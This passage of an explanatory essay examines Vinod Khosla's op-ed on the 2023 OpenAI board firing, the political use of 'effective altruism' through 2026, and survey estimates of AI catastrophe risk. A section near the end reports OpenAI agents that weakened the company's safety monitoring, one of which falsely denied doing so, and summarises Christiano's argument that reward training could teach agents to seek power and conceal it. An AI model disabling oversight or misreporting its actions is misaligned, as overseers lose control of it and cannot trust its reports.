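By calling effective altruism a religion, Khosla accused its followers of believing things without evidence and of putting the group and its doctrine before everything else, including the company whose board they sit on.

The first accusation, that the movement is a cult, fits poorly with its original work. Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can in 2009 as a pledge to donate at least 10% of one's income to the most effective charities, which they aimed to identify by working out how many lives each dollar saved. Asked about the cult charge, Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told a reporter that a group that saved 50,000 lives a year through well-chosen giving "would be some cult" (Roytburg, 2025, *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*).

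It's a good joke, but Khosla was objecting to effective altruists' worries about AI, not to malaria nets. Nobody can run a trial on human extinction, so the case for those worries rests more on argument and expert judgement, which makes the charge of religion more plausible. The charge applies equally to Khosla's confidence that the danger is "vanishingly small".

The Alameda episode is mixed evidence about loyalty within effective altruism. Some effective altruists gave up their jobs because they would not work for a dishonest member of the movement, but one of its central organisations kept him on its board after they had warned it. This looks like the behaviour of an ordinary institution with a rich supporter. Nobody has produced evidence that Toner or McCauley took instructions from the movement.

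The most religious behaviour reported at OpenAI was that of Sutskever, a director with no documented tie to effective altruism. Roberts repeated The Atlantic's report that Sutskever had led employees in chanting "Feel the AGI!" at the 2022 holiday party. He had also commissioned a wooden effigy of an "unaligned" AI, meaning one whose goals don't match those of the people who built it, and set it on fire, according to the same report. His behaviour showed enthusiasm for building AGI as much as fear of it.

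Some critics applied the comparison with religion to the whole AI field. The Nation's *How Sam Altman Ran Afoul of the Keepers of the AI Faith* describes the firing as a "religious schism" in which Altman's side showed "an almost religious faith" in the need to pursue AGI. Andreessen's manifesto fits the comparison, since much of it consists of sentences that begin "We believe" and it ends with a list of "patron saints". Khosla, too, called large visions "axiomatically" risky, a word that implies acceptance without proof. He also described founders like Altman as focused "so totally" on making the world a better place, which takes a lot on trust, since Altman's own board had just accused him of lacking candour.

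Each side can therefore call the other a religion, but neither learns anything about the risk by doing so. The label has still persisted. Torres (2026), a long-standing critic of effective altruism with no sympathy for AI accelerationists, called it "a dangerous cult" in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, and the New York Post called it a "wacky cult".

### The label in Washington

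By late 2025 "effective altruism" had become a term of abuse in American politics, aimed mainly at Anthropic. There is no evidence that officials took the accusation from Khosla, and many other people had made it by then.

On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist and then the White House's AI czar, wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means bending the rules to suit one's own company. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called the attack "perplexing" and said the company was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

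Sacks's post was about Anthropic's commercial motives, but Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, brought effective altruism into the dispute. He said that the "EA" and AI safety lobby had traditionally allied itself with the left and was angry about its lost influence. A week later, Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that Dario Amodei had responded to "inaccurate claims" about the company by agreeing at length with Vice President JD Vance. Hoffman called Anthropic "one of the good guys" and mentioned that his venture firm had invested in it.

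Sacks took up the label himself in November, when he argued that Americans distrusted AI because of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" funded by effective altruist billionaires. For the claim about funding, he cited the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had traced more than $1 billion in spending on existential risk from AI to a small circle of donors. As proof of the complex's effect, he pointed to polling in which 83% of respondents in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms.

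Weiss-Blatt's total may well be right, but the polling doesn't show that the money changed anyone's mind, because China and the United States differ in many other ways. Adelstein also pointed out that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, which are not the dangers these donors have been paying to publicize. Open Philanthropy replied that AI had "enormous potential" as well as "unprecedented risks", and that leaders across the political spectrum shared its view.

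Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also made the accusation in an official announcement on 27 February 2026, after Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its model Claude for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. He wrote on X that the company had cloaked itself in "the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'" and tried to "strong-arm" the military. He also called its terms of service "defective altruism" and said he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

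Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), issued the same day, does not mention effective altruism. The company said it made exceptions for fully autonomous weapons because today's models were not reliable enough, and for mass domestic surveillance because it violated fundamental rights. It promised to challenge any designation in court.

Hegseth and Khosla both attributed their opponents' actions to an ideology, although those opponents had given specific reasons that anyone could hold, whether or not they had heard of effective altruism. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, later made an argument that depended less on guessing at motives, since a buyer can object to a product's values without a theory about its makers' beliefs. He told CNBC that Claude would "pollute" the supply chain because Anthropic had built a "different policy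 preference" into it, according to The Decoder's *US War Department CTO says Anthropic's AI models "pollute" the supply chain*.

Effective altruists were divided about how to respond. In *Department of War*, an EA Forum thread about Hegseth's post, one commenter said they had "never been more proud" to belong to the movement. Another warned that the movement had a public relations problem with "basically half the American political spectrum" and seemed intent on making it worse.

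The attacks peaked in September 2026, after several AI leaders called for slower development. The Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X, and Michael told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from "a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". Scribner (2026) reported in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that President Trump said of the idea that AI might take over, "The whole thing is a hoax."

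Sam Altman was one of the leaders asking for a slowdown. In 2023 Khosla had presented him as the victim of people who took existential risk too seriously. Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis also joined the call, so membership of effective altruism poorly explains who worries about AI.

That month a memo circulated in the White House claiming that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and put "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families". (Some effective altruists work on the welfare of farmed animals, including shrimp.) The memo also listed Amodei among the movement's founders. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported that the memo's author was a Trump political adviser who did not work at the White House, though news reports have called it a White House memo.

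Anthropic's leaders have mostly responded by denying membership. Daniela Amodei, the company's president, told Wired in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology." Amanda Askell, an early employee, said effective altruism was "not a theme of the organization". These statements, like OpenAI's denial in 2023, are weak because they are about identity and not about connections to the movement. Holden Karnofsky, one of the movement's leading figures and Daniela Amodei's husband, works at Anthropic.

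Effective altruism is an easy political target. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which 70% of effective altruists leaned left, about 69% were male and 75% were white. Yet the campaign against the movement does not seem to have reassured the public about AI. A Politico poll found that 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity.

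The left has attacked effective altruism for nearly the opposite reason. Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argues in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* that it gave Silicon Valley's elite a justification for hoarding wealth. When Anthropic went public that November, Shultz (2026) complained in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* that the sale had made its EA-inclined employees billionaires and multimillionaires. Critics have thus accused the same movement of stifling the AI industry and of being its guiding philosophy. Both accusations have some truth, since effective altruists have funded campaigns for regulation and have also helped to build the companies that would be regulated.

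Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP in November 2026 that the movement's ideas were "just strange enough that people genuinely misinterpret them sometimes". In the interview, which eNCA published as *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), he said that AI safety now gets the most emphasis, but that global health and development has received much more of the money for many years.

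## How the op-ed's claims about progress and risk have held up

Khosla also claimed that the firing could have delayed AI's benefits and that its existential risk is minuscule. Neither claim depends on what the directors believed, and both can be compared with what has happened since.

### What the firing cost

The firing did little measurable damage to OpenAI. The company postponed the opening of its store for customised chatbots from late November 2023 to January 2024. The Information reported that more than 100 OpenAI customers contacted Anthropic over the weekend of the firing. The employees' share sale, which valued OpenAI at $86 billion, was in doubt for days but went ahead once Altman was back. In May 2026, news reports put OpenAI's value at $852 billion, almost ten times as much.

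These figures can't show that the board's action was harmless, because Altman was gone for only five days, too short a time to reveal the effects of a lasting removal. If most of the staff had carried out their threat to resign, OpenAI might well have collapsed, as its executives warned the directors.

The collapse of OpenAI would not have stopped AI development. Microsoft had already hired Altman and Brockman, and many of their colleagues would probably have followed them and resumed much the same work. Google announced its Gemini models two weeks after Altman's return, and Anthropic released Claude 3 the following March. Khosla himself said in an interview for *Why Vinod Khosla Is All In on AI* (Rajvanshi, 2024) that Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic would all have state-of-the-art models. His "could have" is still defensible, since breaking up the leading laboratory might have delayed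 the field by some months, but it is much harder to believe that it would have delayed free medicine by years.

### Doctors and tutors

AI doctors have begun to arrive on a small scale. Becker's Hospital Review reported in October 2026 that Utah had approved a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients and reviews the decisions afterwards for the next 400. Utah had already let another company's AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines.

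This is far from free doctors for everyone, but it is close to what Khosla predicted in 2024, when he told Rajvanshi that for the next ten years every professional would have an "AI intern" working under human oversight. In slides from May 2025, Khosla (2025) went further, writing that AI could do most expert work, including that of doctors, before 2030.

The tutors Khosla promised are further along, at least if a chatbot counts as a tutor. Khosla Ventures says on its website that ChatGPT has 800 million weekly users, and any child with a phone can ask it to explain fractions. A good human tutor also notices what the child has not understood and gets them to do the work, so cheap explanations are only part of what Khosla promised.

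If AI medicine eventually saves lives, delaying it means some people will die who would have been saved. How much delay is worth accepting depends on how likely a catastrophe is.

### How likely is a catastrophe?

Khosla compared the risk of a sentient AI killing everyone to the risk from an asteroid. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe at about one in a million per century from an asteroid or comet, and at one in ten from AI. Khosla is unlikely to accept an effective altruist's figure for AI, but the asteroid figure is based on astronomers' surveys of the sky.

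The largest survey of AI researchers closed less than four weeks before the op-ed appeared. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, first released in January 2024, reported answers from 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues. To see whether wording mattered, they gave different respondents different versions of the extinction question:

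- They asked 1,321 people how likely it was that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%.
- Another 655 people answered the same question with a limit of 100 years. Their median was also 5%.
- A further 661 people gave the probability that humans would fail to control advanced AI, with the same result for humanity. Their median was 10%.

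All participants also received a question about the long-run effects of AI that could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median probability of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, was again 5%.

A risk of 5% is 50,000 times Ord's figure for asteroids. But the questions also cover futures in which people survive and permanently lose control of their affairs, so the median for extinction alone would presumably be lower. Khosla's estimate is narrower still because it covers only sentient AI, and it could be correct even if the risk from other AI is high.

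The survey has other weaknesses. Only about one in seven of the roughly 20,000 researchers invited took part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the field's main scientific association, declined and objected that many of the questions took an "AI-doomer" perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. The survey's organisers replied in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that every respondent who finished had answered questions about extinction-like outcomes in two different ways, with similar results. That reply addresses concerns about the wording of individual questions better than it addresses Dietterich's complaint about the assumptions behind the whole questionnaire.

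AI experts are also not necessarily good forecasters. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 study that asked both AI experts and 88 "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting world events, how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The superforecasters' median answer was 0.38%, while the AI experts gave 3%. In related work, college graduates' answers differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how researchers asked the question. These differences are a reason not to treat 5% as a measurement. But even the superforecasters' figure is thousands of times higher than Khosla's comparison implies.

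Some of the survey's results favour Khosla. Of the researchers asked, 55% thought people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding the research. When asked what pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 39% chose faster and 35% slower. Researchers can evidently take the risk seriously without wanting to slow down, though 70% wanted society to give safety research a higher priority.

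The most recent survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, from May and June 2026, covered a different kind of disaster, an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. The experts' median probability of such a catastrophe by 2100 was 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030 and 10% if it is rapid. These figures are not estimates of extinction, since humanity could recover from a disaster that killed a billion people. The institute's summary gives no sample size.

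### When a delay is worth its cost

A simple calculation shows why people who agree about the benefits of AI can still disagree so sharply about delay. It is only an illustration. Let p be the probability of a catastrophe that destroys all the value of the future, r the share of that risk that a delay removes, and c the cost of the delay as a share of the future's value. The delay pays when

p × r > c

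Suppose a delay removes a tenth of the risk, so r is 10%. If p is one in a million, the asteroid level, the delay is worthwhile only if it loses at most 0.00001% of the future's value. If p is 5%, the limit is 0.5%. To convert these shares into time, suppose AI's benefits would arrive at a steady rate over 1,000 years, so that a year's delay loses 0.1% of them.

| Estimate of p | Break-even c | Longest delay worth accepting |
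|---|---|---|
| Asteroid level: 0.0001% | 0.00001% | 53 minutes |
| Superforecasters, 2022: 0.38% | 0.038% | about 4½ months |
| AI experts, 2022: 3% | 0.3% | 3 years |
| AI researchers, 2023: 5% | 0.5% | 5 years |

Counting only the next 100 years divides these delays by ten, which still leaves six months in the last row and about five minutes in the first. Disagreement about how much free doctors are worth can't make up a difference that large. The dispute is therefore largely about p, an empirical question that is hard to answer because nobody can observe how often civilisations survive building advanced AI.

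The value of r also matters, and it can be zero or negative. If OpenAI had collapsed in 2023 while Google and Anthropic carried on, the world would have lost some of the benefits without removing much of the danger. Khosla's later argument about China implies that r is negative, because a Western slowdown would give the technology to a more dangerous owner. If he is right, delay is a mistake no matter how large p is.

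The 2026 forecasts don't show that r is high. The forecast risk is 10% with rapid progress and 2% with slow progress, and participants said that rapid progress leaves society less time to adapt. But in the slow scenario AI is only a capable assistant by 2030, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans. A single company can't move the world from the rapid scenario to the slow one by pausing.

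### The dangers Khosla ranked higher

Khosla's record is better on the near-term dangers he ranked highest, such as the manipulation of voters in 2024. That January, voters in New Hampshire received robocalls imitating President Biden's voice. Later in the year Khosla pointed to Russian interference in the election and wrote that more powerful AI could make it much worse. There is no good evidence, however, that the use of AI to mislead voters decided the result.

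Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI also rose, from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. That total includes a lot of fraud that did not require AI, and Khosla had cyberwar in mind rather than theft.

China had not overtaken the United States in AI by late 2026, but its best models were only months behind. Khosla was right to expect a close race. Fortune (2026) reported that in March he was still describing a "techno-economic war" between the two countries.

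None of this is strong evidence about the risk of extinction, since AI could still escape human control in a world where China is a serious rival and criminals use AI. The record does support Khosla's view that policymakers should attend to ordinary harms. Experts in the 2026 survey gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event killing at least 50 people or doing $100 billion in damage. They most often expected it to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks.

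### Warnings from inside the industry

During 2026 OpenAI disclosed incidents in which its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, did things nobody had authorised. Fortune reported that the company had published 19 cases by mid-October. According to ABC News, agents in two later cases treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of them then falsely denied having done so.

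These incidents were far from an existential catastrophe, and they can't show how likely one is. But they undermine Khosla's decision to rank only *sentient* AI as a remote danger, because an agent can disable a monitor without being sentient. OpenAI said the behaviour could be harmless over-persistence, but also that it had no satisfying explanation for it.

In September the researcher Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reported that Dario Amodei called for slower development a few days later, on 12 September. *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026) reported that both men backed him the same day. "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," Altman wrote (Gupta, 2026, *Elon Musk,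 Sam Altman back Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's call*). He added that this had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI for weeks. Not all tech leaders agreed (Gonzalez, 2026, *Tech leaders take opposing positions on AI slowdown*).

Altman knows more than most people about what OpenAI's models can do, and a slowdown could cost his company money. But an industry-wide slowdown would also hold back its competitors, and he could agree to one without holding any particular estimate of the risk. His statement does more damage to the op-ed's argument about founders, because Khosla had asked readers to trust founders over cautious outsiders, and the founder he was defending now wanted more caution.

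Other people in the industry did give numbers, and *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists several. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50%, without a time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. These people chose to speak up during a public alarm, so their estimates are much weaker evidence of what researchers in general think than a survey is.

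Three days before Amodei's call, Paul Christiano, who had led AI safety work at the US government's AI Safety Institute, announced that he was joining the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he put the risk of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and wrote that most people could die if it happened.

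Christiano's argument has two steps. First, AI may soon be able to do all the research needed to improve AI. Each improvement would then produce more and better automated researchers, and within six months the field could make more algorithmic progress than it had in nearly a decade. Second, developers train their agents to earn as much reward as possible, which could teach an agent to seek power and hide what it is doing whenever this brings more reward. He thought the recent incidents had made this more than a theoretical possibility.

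He described his percentages as subjective beliefs, and no model produced them. His appointment by OpenAI does not make them correct, and he said that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of its safety practices. The appointment does show that OpenAI no longer thinks fear of losing control of AI disqualifies someone from overseeing the company, whereas Khosla had treated much the same fear as a reason to remove directors.

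### What Khosla says now

Khosla has changed his tone about the risk more than his conclusions. In December 2023 he dismissed sentient AI as not worth discussing, but in 2024 he wrote about it at length in a Khosla Ventures essay, *AI: Dystopia or Utopia?* The essay calls a "sentient, independent, malevolent AI" probably the most significant threat that AI poses, and one "we must take seriously". It accepts that AI could rapidly surpass human control. But it also calls the risk small, compares it with an asteroid again, and says that falling behind China is far more dangerous.

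Khosla now says more about safety policy. He wants the federal government to spend more on safety research, and told Rajvanshi that this should be the main use of national funding in universities. He also thinks AI systems should be required to include "off switches" after suitable testing, and called President Biden's executive order on AI "reasonably balanced". But he opposes aggressive regulation and any slowdown, and thinks treaties are pointless because nobody can verify how a country uses AI. Christiano, by contrast, thinks international coordination is necessary to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

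Khosla's main technical argument is that AI either is powerful enough to understand and follow our directions or isn't, and "we can't have it both ways". He treats understanding directions and following them as one ability, but an employee can fully understand an instruction and still ignore it. Christiano worries about systems that understand what people want but have learned to pursue something else. Khosla also argues that there will be many AIs, which are unlikely to all turn against humanity at once. This is somewhat reassuring, but less so if developers train them in similar ways and they share the same faults.

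Khosla has not softened towards the directors. In the 2024 interview he called them "EA nuts" and "religious bigots". In his slides from May 2025, he described "doomtalk" as a luxury of Ivy League academics and wrote that the real nightmare is "losing to bad regimes, not rogue code". He also called for overfunding safety, provided that this does not stop progress.

By 2026 Khosla was talking mostly about jobs and the distribution of wealth. *When Robots Take Over* (Harris, 2026), a June podcast, lists mass job losses, a trillion-dollar plan to share AI's gains and competition with China among the topics he discussed. In July he joined more than 200 economists and technology figures in signing a letter that asked policymakers for "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" to steer AI. *Prominent economists, tech executives call for new regulatory approach to AI* (Deutscher, 2026) quotes the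 letter as warning of large-scale job displacement. By signing it, he moved towards regulation without calling for a slowdown.

Later that month, Musk predicted that money would not matter by 2036. Khosla replied that this would be true "only if the politics permits this great abundance" and linked to his 2024 essay, which he evidently still stood by (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked*). For reassurance, the essay cites experts including Christiano, who, by Khosla's account, says that alignment problems are real but that researchers are gradually tackling them. Less than two months after Khosla's reply, Christiano wrote that the industry was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Khosla does not appear to have commented publicly on that warning or on Altman's support for a slowdown.
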